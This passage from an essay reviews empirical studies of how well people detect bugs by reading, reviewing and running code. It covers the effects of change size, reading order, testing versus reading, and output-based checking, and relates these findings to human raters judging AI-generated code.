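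*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) traced bugs at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, from their fixes back to the changes that had introduced them. About 27,000 changes remained after filtering, and 54% of the reviewed changes had introduced at least one bug. Reviewers' experience and workload were both related to how often the changes they reviewed introduced bugs. The method attributes each bug to whichever change last touched the lines that the fix later altered. This can wrongly implicate harmless changes, so the 54% is best treated as a rough figure.

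In *Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey (2016) surveyed 88 of Mozilla's core developers about what makes a good review. The developers named the reviewer's familiarity with the code and thorough feedback among the main factors. Their opinion is informed, since they review code constantly, but the survey did not measure how many errors they catch.

None of these field measures gives the share of errors that reviewers detect, because nobody knows how many errors the code contained. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* explains that the share of review comments pointing to a possible defect doesn't measure how many defects reviewers find. A different Microsoft paper is often quoted for putting that share at only about 15%, but a reviewer who catches all three bugs in a change and makes 17 other comments will also score 15%.

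Knowing the code probably helps, but these studies don't support a precise estimate of how much. Field studies can't easily measure it either, because teams tend to give difficult changes to the people who know the code best, which could make those people look worse at finding errors than they are.

### Larger changes

Reviewers have more to hold in mind when there is more code, and they usually read it faster. Baum and colleagues' participants reviewed one small change and two large ones. The reading speeds below are calculated from the average times.

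| Change | Lines shown | Average time | Lines per hour | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 8.5 minutes | about 220 | 59% |
| Large, mostly reorganised code | 490 | 24 minutes | about 1,230 | 35% |
| Large, new search feature | 233 | 27 minutes | about 520 | 35% |

The changes contained different bugs, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked only at swapped arguments like the ones in `columnMoved`. Participants found that bug in the small change 76% of the time. They found each of two bugs of the same type in one of the large changes 32% to 40% of the time, depending on the bug and on which large change came first.

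This is strong evidence that people miss more in large changes, but it doesn't show why. Baum and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overloaded, read too fast, or lost motivation. Participants read only the small change at close to the slow pace that Kemerer and Paulk recommend. But speed can't fully explain the result, because participants read one large change more than twice as fast as the other and found the same share of bugs in both. Much of the code in the one they read faster had only been moved.

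Forty-five of the participants also took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing sums. People with higher scores tended to find more of the bugs that could be spotted only by connecting separate pieces of code, such as the swapped arguments. The correlation was modest (0.24), and it was practically zero for all other bugs. A good memory seemed necessary for finding many of the bugs that involved separate pieces of code, but it didn't guarantee success.

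*The effects of change decomposition on code review* tested with 28 developers whether splitting a large change into smaller ones improves review. Splitting led to fewer false alarms, but participants did not find more defects. They had the same total amount of code to read either way.

Baum and colleagues point out that larger changes contain more defects, so reviewers can find a greater number while missing a greater share. Data from real projects can therefore appear to contradict their result. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), for example, found in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* that reviewers report more defects in larger changes.

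*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a much larger study, found a more complicated pattern. The researchers collected 330,343 proposed changes from 182 projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and checked which of the changed files were later involved in a bug fix. The rate was lowest for changes of around ten files and higher for very small and very large changes. The researchers suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. Another possibility is that developers often make tiny changes to code that is already troublesome.

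Reviewers give each file less attention as changes grow. In the same data, every additional file lowered the odds that a given file would get a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held, ten more files would cut the odds by 60%. But files that got more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so comments are a poor guide to how well someone has checked the code.

### The order in which people read

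Most review tools list files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether this order affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files, without telling them it contained bugs. One bug was the faulty discount condition shown above. The other was a missing `break` statement in the UK case of code that adjusted shipping costs by country. Without it, the program also carried out the next instruction and doubled the UK cost.

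Half of the participants, roughly, saw the discount file first and the shipping file last. The rest saw them the other way round.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount condition | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount bug is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), but the one for the missing `break` easily could be (p = 0.35). Perhaps the missing `break` is easier to spot because every other country has one. Finding the discount bug requires comparing the documentation with the exact condition, and a tiring reader might skip that check. This explanation is a guess, and the experiment was too small to show that order matters more for one bug than for the other.

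Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters said afterwards that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

In this experiment, the odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when it came last, and there was no clear effect for the other bug. Later accounts have overstated this result. Rahman and colleagues, for example, write that reviewers were 64% more likely to catch a bug in the first file than one in the last.

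Rahman and colleagues' own data suggest order has a small effect in practice. The share of files later involved in a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. Some of that rise may have nothing to do with attention, because alphabetical position depends on a file's name and folder, which are related to what kind of file it is. The measure is also loose, since it counted more than half of all files as having had a hidden bug.

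Showing a large change in a better order might help reviewers find bugs, but the evidence is weak. Baum and colleagues showed each participant the two large changes, one in an order meant to be easier to follow, for example with related code together, and the other in a worse order. Participants found a median of 10.1 bugs per hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but they had 50.

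### From colleagues' changes to strangers' answers

Most of this research covers developers reviewing changes to a shared project, but a contractor rating a model's answer usually sees a self-contained piece of code, with no other files that it could break. Knowledge of callers and old design decisions matters less for such code, so unfamiliarity may hinder contractors less than it hinders the developers in the field studies.

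When a user intends to paste the answer into an existing project, they may know facts that aren't in the request, such as that prices are in cents. The rater sees only the request, so they can't find an error that depends on such a fact, however much time or skill they have. A colleague who didn't know this could ask the author, and would probably care about the answer because they both have to maintain the program.

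Baum and colleagues' participants were more like contractors. None had contributed to the text editor, they couldn't see the rest of its code, and they had nobody to ask. But the researchers told them to look for bugs, and each large change contained nine or ten. "I am rarely exposed to code that bad", one participant commented. People who rate code from current models see far fewer bugs per program, so they may search less hard.

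The findings on size and order probably carry over better, because they seem to depend more on attention and memory than on knowledge of a project. Raters who compare two long answers have twice as much to read, and if they read the second less carefully, they will miss more of its errors and give it an unfair advantage. Showing the answers in random order, as Kabir and colleagues did, spreads this advantage evenly between the models, but raters still miss the errors.

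## Whether running code finds more errors than reading it

Experiments in which people read some programs and tested others have given conflicting results about which method finds more faults. In the best known of them, professional programmers found more by reading. Running code on the right input would still expose many of the faults described so far. For example, it would show that a customer at level 2 gets no discount, and that adding a number to one list changes all the others.

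### Reading and testing at NASA

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 74 people to find the faults in small programs. (A journal published the study in 1987.) The participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland, in two groups, and 32 professionals from NASA and the Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals wrote software for controlling satellites from the ground and had an average of ten years' experience. Everyone used three techniques, each on a different program:

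- Code reading by stepwise abstraction: the reader has the code and the specification, but runs nothing. Starting with the smallest pieces of code, the reader works out what each one does, combines these descriptions into descriptions of larger pieces, and ends with a description of the whole program to compare with the specification.
- Functional testing: the tester has the specification and can run the program, but cannot see the code. The tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tries inputs from each group and from the boundaries between them.
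- Structural testing: the tester reads the code and chooses inputs that together make every statement run at least once. Only after the last run does the tester receive the specification and check the outputs against it.

One of the programs handled lists of up to five numbers. Its `first` routine should return the first number in a list, or 0 if the list is empty. This is a simplified Python version with the original fault:

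```python
def first(numbers):
    if len(numbers) <= 1:
        return 0
    return numbers[0]
```

A reader using stepwise abstraction would describe this as "returns 0 if the list has at most one number, and otherwise returns the first number". The specification mentions only empty lists, so the mismatch is plain. A functional tester would probably try an empty list, a list of one and a full list. A structural tester might stop after the first and last rows of this table, which between them run every line:

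| List | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| `[]` | 0 | 0 |
| `[7]` | 7 | 0 |
| `[7, 4]` | 7 | 7 |

The four programs in the study were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total. Most were mistakes that the original programmers had made, and the researchers inserted the rest. These are the averages for each group:

| | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
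| Faults found per program: first student group (29) | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| Faults found per program: second student group (13) | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |
| Faults found per program: professionals (32) | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |
| Faults found per hour: first student group | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Faults found per hour: second student group | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Faults found per hour: professionals | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

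The professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than they averaged with the two kinds of testing (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). The reported differences imply that they found roughly 60% of the faults by reading, 50% by functional testing and 39% by structural testing. They also found faults clearly faster by reading. They did better by reading even though most of their previous experience was with functional testing, they had only a four-hour tutorial on all three techniques, and the code had no comments.

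The students' results were less favourable to reading. In the first group, reading and functional testing did about equally well, and both beat structural testing. The second group showed no clear difference between the techniques, but it had only 13 people. In both groups, the differences in how many errors students found per hour could be due to chance.

The hourly rates also leave out the time a tester needs to find the cause of a wrong output. A reader who finds a fault already knows where it is. This difference matters to a developer who will fix the code, but less to a rater who only has to reject it.

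How well each technique worked depended on the type of fault. Across all three groups, readers found about 47% of interface faults, which involve wrong assumptions about other parts of a program, while functional testers found 31% and structural testers 25%. For control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, functional testers found 67%, structural testers 49% and readers 43%. Structural testers were worst at noticing that something was missing from the code, and 44% of them found no faults of this kind, probably because tests designed to run every existing line cannot run missing code.

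The result for interface faults may be partly due to one program. Six of the 13 were in the list program, on which the professionals' reading was especially fast. Basili and Selby also acknowledge that other people might have classified the faults differently.

### Why testers missed faults

A tester has to choose an input that makes the program fail and then notice the failure. Basili and Selby could measure these steps separately because their software secretly recorded every input. In the two groups for which they report this, the testers' inputs exposed 68% of the faults on average, and the testers reported 70% of those. Multiplying the two gives about 48% of all the faults, and the testers failed at each step at nearly the same rate.

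Some of the output errors that testers overlooked were minor. One program printed the error message "word to long", and most testers who saw it didn't report the misspelling. But for about a fifth of all control faults, testers also produced a wrong output and failed to report it.

The professionals' tests ran 97% of the statements on average, but the share of statements run didn't correlate with the number of faults found. A faulty line can run and still give the right answer, as the `first` routine illustrates.

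The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. Across the three techniques, they guessed 75% on average, when the true figure was about 50%. After reading, higher estimates generally went with higher actual shares (a correlation of 0.79), but after functional testing there was no correlation.

Basili (1997) recalls in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* that readers in the study correctly estimated they had found about half of the faults, while functional testers wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them. Over 90% of the participants nevertheless believed that functional testing had worked best. Perhaps correct outputs reassure testers even when the inputs were poorly chosen, whereas readers who struggle through difficult code know which parts they didn't understand.

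### The opposite result with students

Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, ran a similar experiment eight times with a total of 455 students at four universities in Spain and Uruguay. They compared stepwise reading with equivalence partitioning and branch testing. Equivalence partitioning is much like Basili and Selby's functional testing. Branch testing resembles structural testing but is stricter, because the tests must make every decision in the code come out each possible way. The C programs had 146 to 209 lines and seven faults each.

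Testing did much better than reading. Equivalence partitioning had an average success rate of 79% and branch testing 78%, compared with 47% for reading. Reading did worse than both kinds of testing in all six runs that included it. The other two runs left it out because time was short.

Much of the gap may come from the scoring. Readers got credit only for faults they reported, while testers got credit for writing a test that would make the program fail, even if they didn't notice the failure. In Uruguay, the students had no computers and never ran their tests.

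Basili and Selby's testers noticed only 70% of the faults their tests exposed. If the same had been true of the students, their 79% would have fallen to about 55%, much closer to the readers' 47%. Scoring Basili and Selby's experiment as Juristo and colleagues scored theirs, by the faults that tests exposed, would also change its result. Testers would have been credited with 68% of the faults, and readers across all three groups with 54%. Among the professionals alone, the techniques would have been almost level, at 62% for testing and about 60% for reading.

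Both ways of scoring can be useful. If a computer compares every output with an exact specification, exposing a fault is nearly the same as catching it. A rater who judges whether the output looks right also has to notice the fault.

Experience may explain some of the remaining difference. Juristo and colleagues studied only students, and Basili and Selby's students also did no better by reading than by functional testing. In *Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques*, Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues describe a similar experiment that Kamsties and Lott ran in 1995 with 50 students who had little experience of the language or the techniques. Kamsties and Lott found that any of the techniques could be as effective as the others if time did not matter.

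The choice of programs matters too, especially for reading. In Juristo and colleagues' experiment, readers did only slightly worse than testers on one program but much worse on the other two. The researchers could not explain the difference, because one of the harder programs was very similar to the easier one. The two kinds of testing were less sensitive to the type of fault. An experiment with three or four programs can therefore make reading look better or worse than it is by accident.

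### Careful reading and quick reading

Neither experiment tested what most raters do. Basili and Selby's professionals spent an average of 2 hours 45 minutes on each program, and the time did not clearly differ between techniques. The three programs averaged about 227 lines, so the professionals covered about 80 lines an hour, less than half the 200 lines an hour that Kemerer and Paulk tested as a speed limit. A rater with ten minutes cannot describe what every part of a program does, combine the descriptions and compare the result with the request.

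Basili thinks his study with Selby favoured reading over testing, unlike earlier studies, because its readers used a specific method. Hetzel had found reading worse than testing in the 1970s, and Myers had found group reviews and testing equally effective. Basili writes that reading in those studies was "simply reading", with no particular technique. His explanation does not fit the results of Juristo and colleagues, whose students used a technique called stepwise abstraction and still did badly.

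After the experiment, Basili's laboratory at NASA made reading part of its normal development process, and was surprised to find that this hardly reduced the number of defects. Programmers may have read carelessly because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. Basili reports that a further experiment supported this explanation, because people read more effectively when they knew they couldn't test afterwards.

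The laboratory then tried Cleanroom, a development method in which programmers check their code by reading it and leave the testing to others. In the first project, reading took up about half of coding time, compared with the usual 10%, and two developers read all the code. The failure rate in later testing fell by 25%. But only 26% of the faults the readers found were caught by both, which Basili took as a sign that they were not applying the technique consistently. The low overlap also means that the second reader found many faults the first had missed.

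People who use AI-generated code often check it by running it, but not the way Basili and Selby's testers did. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), about 53% of scientists' accounts of checking such code mentioned running it to see whether it worked without errors, 23% looking at the output, and 19% reading the code. Only 8% mentioned comparing the output with a known result, and 3% unit tests. A program can run without an error message and still give wrong answers, so the most common check would have missed most of the faults in these experiments.

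*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that professionals, novices and non-developers reported relying about equally on running AI-generated code to see what happens. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked such code before using it.

### What a run can and cannot show

Running a program shows what it does, whereas a reader has to work it out and may misremember what a library function does or lose track of a variable. A run also immediately shows whether the code starts, whether the libraries it needs exist, and whether it handles the example in the request.

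The observation applies only to the inputs tried. Suppose a fault affects a share f of all inputs, and a rater who sees a wrong output notices it with probability v. If the rater tries n inputs at random, and each gives a separate chance to notice, the chance of catching the fault is

1 − (1 − fv)ⁿ.

With v at 70%, this gives:

| Inputs affected by the fault | 3 inputs tried | 30 inputs tried | 300 inputs tried |
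|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 19% | 88% |

A rater who tries three inputs has little chance of catching a fault that affects one input in a hundred. But raters don't choose inputs at random. Those who deliberately try empty lists, repeated values and numbers on a boundary will do much better than the table suggests, while those who try three ordinary examples will learn little from the third that the first didn't show. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, some raters' own simple tests misled them in this way.

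The rater must also know the right output, which is hard to work out for a program that forecasts sales or simulates an ocean. A rater who doesn't know it can sometimes still partly check the result, although a wrong result can pass such checks. For example, a sorted list must contain the same items as the original, and percentages of a whole must add up to 100.

Writing down the expected result before running the code can prevent a rater from accepting whatever appears on the screen. It doesn't remove human error, though, since Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted about half of the incorrect statements about what a function should return.

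A test doesn't show how the code will behave under conditions the rater can't reproduce, such as a thousand simultaneous users or a failed connection. Reading has an advantage here, because a reader can consider every input that might reach a line of code. A reader who sees a division can ask whether the divisor might ever be zero, then run the program on an input that makes it zero to see what happens.

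### Showing what happens on each line

To inspect a value in the middle of a program, people usually have to add a line that prints it, run the program again and work out which part of the output belongs to which line. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an editor that automatically shows the values of the variables beside each line and updates them whenever the code changes.

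The 17 participants, mostly students, had ten minutes for each of two tasks and received five AI-written suggestions per task. Eight had the live display, and the other nine could run the code and print values in the usual way. The experiment therefore compared two ways of running code and had no group that only read it.

One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text. If there was a tie, the program should return the pair that came first alphabetically. None of the five suggestions was fully correct. One of them returned whichever tied pair had appeared last in the text, which is sometimes the right answer by luck:

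| Text | Most common pairs | Correct result | Suggestion's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cdcdabab` | `ab` and `cd`, twice each | `ab` | `ab` |
| `ababcdcd` | `ab` and `cd`, twice each | `ab` | `cd` |

Someone who sees only the final result for the first text has no reason to suspect a fault. A display of the counts shows the tie in both cases, which prompts the viewer to ask how the program resolves it. Five of the eight participants with the live display found the problem by noticing the equal counts. The other three found it by reading the code or trying their own inputs.

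Three of the nine people without the display accepted a faulty suggestion. One never ran the code. The other two tested only one suggestion, on the input supplied, and didn't notice the tie. One of these two had trusted an incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically.

In the other task, calculating statistics from a table of data about dogs, two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without the display ran out of time before deciding which suggestions worked. One had been adding print statements to each suggestion in turn and lost track of which ones looked promising.

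All six failures occurred in the group without the live display. This is encouraging, but the difference on each task, three failures out of nine against none out of eight, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206). Ferdowsi and colleagues' conclusion that the display leads to more accurate judgments is stronger than these numbers support.

There is better evidence that the display changed how people worked. On the data task, people with the display spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel where they could read the suggestions, compared with 30% for people without it. People with the display also found the task less demanding and less frustrating. On the letter-pair task, the difference in reading time was smaller and could be due to chance.

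Participants gave sensible reasons for treating the tasks differently. The data task used library functions they didn't know well, so they learned little from reading the code. They also assumed that the code only had to work on the table they had, in which case a correct result for that table was enough. The letter-pair program had to work for any text, so they paid more attention to how it worked. Raters could use the same distinction. A single run may be enough to judge code that makes one chart from one file, but it isn't enough for a function that thousands of people will use.

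### Votes cast with results in view

BigCodeArena, the website that runs two models' programs side by side, collected 4,731 votes, far more data than these experiments provide. Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see the results of running code to judge it reliably. That is plausible for web pages and games, but their data can't establish it, because no group of people judged the same programs without the results. They did make this comparison with AI judges, asking 15 models to predict the users' votes, first from the conversation and code alone and then with the results added, such as printed output or a screenshot. The possible answers were A, B or a tie, so random guessing would match the votes about a third of the time.

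| AI judge | Agreement without results | Agreement with results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Agreement rose for 13 of the 15 models. It fell for both versions of InternVL3, which suggests that some models couldn't make good use of the extra information.

Some improvement was to be expected, because seeing the results gave the judges more of the information that the voters had. If users preferred a gallery for its colours, a screenshot would help a model predict that, even if the gallery's code was faulty. The judges still had less information than the voters, since a screenshot of the opening page doesn't show what happens when someone clicks a button.

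The table measures agreement with people's preferences, and nobody established separately which programs were correct. Showing results can also introduce errors, because a rater who sees a beautiful page may stop looking for faults that the page doesn't display, much as a well-written answer persuaded readers in Kabir and colleagues' study. No experiment described here has measured how often this happens.

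### Judging outputs instead of code

People who find code hard to judge can judge its results instead. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that writes several candidate programs and several tests, then asks the user about the tests before showing any code. In one of the paper's examples, the user requests a function that checks whether a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The system might ask whether `aa_bb_cc` should count. If the user says no, because they wanted exactly two sequences, the system discards every candidate that accepts `aa_bb_cc`.

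To save the user's time, the system asks first about the test that best divides the candidates. If a candidates pass a test and b fail it, the test's score is the smaller number divided by the larger:

min(a, b) / max(a, b).

With ten candidates, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. A test that nine pass and one fails scores 0.11. A test that all ten pass scores 0, since it can't help choose between them. But if all ten share a fault, no test of that fault will divide them, so the system is unlikely to ask about it.

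In a study with 15 programmers, those using the system were significantly more likely to judge AI-generated code correctly and found the work less mentally demanding. Part of the benefit may have come from the system removing some wrong candidates beforehand. In a separate test, asking a simulated user up to five questions raised the share of first-choice programs that were correct by about 46 percentage points. That user took every answer from a correct program, so the gain is closer to an upper limit than to what people would achieve.

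In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had eleven university students with no experience of SQL, a language for querying databases, help choose the right query for each of 240 questions. The students saw a question in English, a tiny database and several possible answers, and picked the right answer for that database without reading any code.

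One task was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names on both lists. This gives the right answer on most databases. But if Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither has both. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even experts would struggle to spot this error by reading the query, but anyone can see from the output that "Alice" is wrong.

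The method depends on finding a small database on which the plausible queries return different results. The system generates large random databases, looks for one where the results differ, and then removes rows while trying to preserve the difference. The students saw databases with about eight rows on average, while the sample databases that came with the questions had tens of thousands, far too many for a person to check.

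Because people make mistakes, the system doesn't discard a query after one unfavourable answer. It lowers the probability that the query is correct, using Bayes' theorem. Suppose the model gives query A a 60% chance of being right and query B 40%, and that raters pick the right output 80% of the time. If a rater picks B's output, the probability of B becomes

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%.

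If a second rater independently does the same, it rises to 91%. The real system also estimated how reliable each student was from how well their answers matched other students' answers and the model's predictions.

Two or three students answered each question, using an average of fewer than two databases per question. Individual students chose the right option 72% of the time. After combining their answers, the system picked the right query for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for the model's first choice. Database experts had earlier written queries for the same questions, and 75% of those were right.

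| Difficulty of the question | Model alone | With students' answers | Database experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% |

The experts wrote their queries without a model's suggestions, so comparing them with the students doesn't show that judging outputs works better than reading code. Two of the researchers also used the students' system to establish the correct answers, and changed 61 of the 240 expert queries as a result. They kept the experts' version when a question was ambiguous, and the lead contact for the original data agreed with the corrections. But both the researchers and the students could have missed errors that the system's small databases didn't expose.

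The method also can't find a correct query that the model never wrote. At least one of the model's 16 most frequent candidates was correct for 88% of the questions, but for only 69% of the hardest ones. Newer models would probably raise these figures, but they also write much longer programs, which makes it harder to construct a small and revealing input.

A few of the students said the work was so boring that they wouldn't want to do it again. Some questions required awkward arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. Others were ambiguous. If a question asks how many friends Kyle has, and the database contains two students named Kyle, no output is clearly right. Someone who sees only outputs also can't distinguish between two queries that always return the same results, even if one takes a second and the other takes an hour.

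## Which errors survive human review

A reviewer can spot an unclosed bracket just by reading the code, but has to know the correct tax rule to notice that a program applies the wrong one. Reviews therefore remove some kinds of error far more thoroughly than others, and the errors that survive are not representative of those in the original code.

Researchers usually sort bugs by their technical form, such as errors of logic or misuse of memory. To predict what reviewers will miss, it is more useful to ask what a reader would need in order to notice the error:

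| What the reader needs | Example of an error | Would an ordinary run show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The line alone | an unclosed bracket | yes |
| The whole function | a function that keeps calling itself | yes |
| The specification | "and" where the rule says "or" | only if the tester knows the rule |
| Outside documentation | a library function that does more than its name suggests | sometimes |
| Other files | two values passed in the wrong order | if the run uses both files and someone checks the result |
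| A particular input or timing | a crash when text and numbers are mixed | only with that input or timing |

These classes overlap, and which one an error belongs to depends on the reader. Unless readers know a library by heart, they have to suspect a problem before they look anything up in its documentation. Missing code can belong to almost any class and is especially hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

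### Errors visible in the code itself

An error that breaks the rules of the language rarely survives, because the program won't start. Errors that need the whole function are a little harder to see. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reproduce a function by an early code model, which was supposed to return a list of numbers. This rearranged version has the same fault:

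```python
def make_a_pile(n):
    if n % 2:
        rest = make_a_pile(n + 1)
    else:
        rest = make_a_pile(n + 2)
    return [n] + rest
```

If both branches of a function call the function again, it never returns. Someone who checks the code one line at a time may find nothing odd, because each line is valid. A reader notices the error by asking where the function stops, and a single run on any number exposes it by crashing.

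A rater could reject correct code because it looks wrong. Another function in the survey finds how often the most common substring of a text occurs, counting only substrings that are within a minimum and maximum length and don't contain too many different letters. The code never uses the maximum, which looks like a forgotten requirement, but its answers are right because a long substring can't occur more often than the shorter ones inside it.

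Gao and colleagues also cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models for coding. Respondents found syntax errors the easiest to fix. The errors they found hard to diagnose included misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases. This ordering fits the table, but it is based on opinion and can't account for errors the respondents never noticed.

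### Missing code

The best evidence on missing code comes from a security experiment. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' vacations. Participants read the change, about 140 lines, as text on a website and were not told that the study was about security. Each saw one of two versions, both of which failed to check something that users entered.

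One version built a database query by joining pieces of text:

```java
"SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"
```

Someone who enters a fragment of query language instead of an ID can change what the query does. This attack is SQL injection, and textbooks illustrate it with very similar lines. The other version accepted a number without checking its limits, so that a negative number benefited the user. This simplified method has the same kind of fault:

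```java
void takeVacation(Employee e, int days) {
    if (days <= e.daysLeft) {
        e.daysLeft = e.daysLeft - days;
    }
}
```

A request for 5 days of leave works, and a request for more days than the employee has left does nothing. A request for −10 days passes the balance check and adds 10 days to the balance. Each line does what it appears to do, and the fault is a missing check for numbers below 1.

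Braz and colleagues also inserted an ordinary corner-case bug into both versions. After the first review, they told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Fault | Found in first review | Found after the warning | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 | 65 of 80 (81%) |
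| Unchecked negative number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Corner-case bug | 76 of 146 (52%) | 0 | 76 of 146 (52%) |

The paper says that developers were seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection, but this is a ratio of odds. The share of people who found it was about three times as high. (The paper also gives 18% for the negative number, although its own counts make it 21%.)

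Both versions lacked a check, so it seems to matter whether the remaining code contains a suspicious line. Eighteen of the reasons participants gave for finding the SQL injection were that it is common and easy to notice. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two groups found the corner-case bug about equally often, and finding that bug did not predict finding the vulnerability.

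Some people who found the vulnerability only after the warning said they had first looked for other things, such as good programming practice. The warning helped much less when the vulnerability was an unchecked negative number, and some people reviewing that code mistook the corner-case bug for the vulnerability. No group reviewed the code again without a warning, so the second look alone might have helped. But nobody found the corner-case bug the second time, which suggests that by then people were looking only for security problems. The experiment also had just one example of each kind of fault, and other unchecked numbers may be easier to spot.

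AI agents, which write code with little supervision, also leave out protective checks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 vulnerabilities in agents' code that had passed its tests. Its category "missing mitigation" covers defences that an agent had to infer from the purpose of the task because the starting code had no example to copy. A reviewer has to make the same inference to notice that the defence is missing.

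### Errors that need the specification

Aircraft parts may need an inspection after a certain number of flying hours or a certain number of flights, whichever comes first. With invented limits, a function for this might read:

```python
def inspection_due(hours, flights):
    return hours >= 500 and flights >= 300
```

The function calls for an inspection only when a part has passed both limits, so a part with 900 hours and 250 flights would not get one. The code is tidy and consistent, and only someone who knows the rule can tell that `and` should be `or`.

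*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on an inserted bug of this kind and on four others that broke professional conventions. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. A reviewer could detect one error, a single tax rate in place of rising bands, from the arithmetic, probably because many people and models know what tax calculations normally look like. The percentages come from a handful of functions and don't carry over to people. Still, a human rater who has never worked with aircraft has no better way than an AI reviewer to see the error in `inspection_due`.

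A reader who has the specification must also compare it closely with the code. In Fregnan and colleagues' study, reviewers could read the discount rule in the documentation, but about half missed the faulty condition. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study had a description of each function and still accepted many assertions that contradicted it.

### Errors that need documentation or other files

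This line of Python is meant to remove the ending from a file name:

```python
name = filename.rstrip(".txt")
```

In a study by Kabir and colleagues, participants often missed errors that they would have needed documentation or a programming environment to confirm. The Python expression `filename.rstrip(".txt")`, meant to remove a file extension, contains an error of this kind. It turns `data.txt` into `data` but `report.txt` into `repor`, because `rstrip` removes any of the characters in `.txt` from the end, including the final "t" of "report". A reader who assumes from its name that `rstrip` removes a suffix will accept the line, and so will a tester who tries only `data.txt`.

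Other errors, like the swapped column positions in Baum and colleagues' experiment, become visible only when the reader opens another file. Reading can work well for these. Basili and Selby's readers, who had the whole program, found more interface faults than the testers did. A rater who has only part of the program can't check one file against the other.

Reviewers of Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, often missed security flaws that depend on surrounding code. *A security perspective on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) classified 71 flaws that reviewers had caught and 114 that they had missed. (The abstract swaps these numbers.) Errors typical of C++, such as using an object after the program has deleted it, made up 11% of the caught flaws and 29% of the missed ones. Flaws that let an attacker run a script in someone else's web page made up 21%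 of the caught flaws and 10% of the missed ones.

These counts don't give detection rates, because the caught flaws came from a keyword search of review comments and the missed ones came from a public list of vulnerabilities. The keywords may also have matched some types of flaw better than others.

The C++ result surprised the researchers, who point out that a reviewer can usually check for such errors by looking at the changed code and a little around it. However, a line that uses an object looks the same whether or not another function has already deleted that object. The reviewer has to think to check, and most of the time the object is still there. The researchers suggest that Chromium's reviewers are more alert to the typical problems of browsers than to the general hazards of C++.

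### Errors that need a particular input or timing

Gao and colleagues' survey includes a function written by GPT-3.5 that takes a dictionary, a Python structure that stores values under labels called keys. The function should return True if the keys are all lower-case text or all upper-case text, and False otherwise. It checks the case of each key in turn, so it crashes if it reaches a number. It crashes on the keys `"a"` and `8`, but correctly returns False for `"a"`, `"B"` and `8` because it stops at `"B"`. Someone could therefore test it with a number and still miss the fault.

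Timing errors can survive even when the tester chooses the right input. Here is a simple booking program:

```python
if seats_left(flight) > 0:
    book_seat(flight, customer)
```

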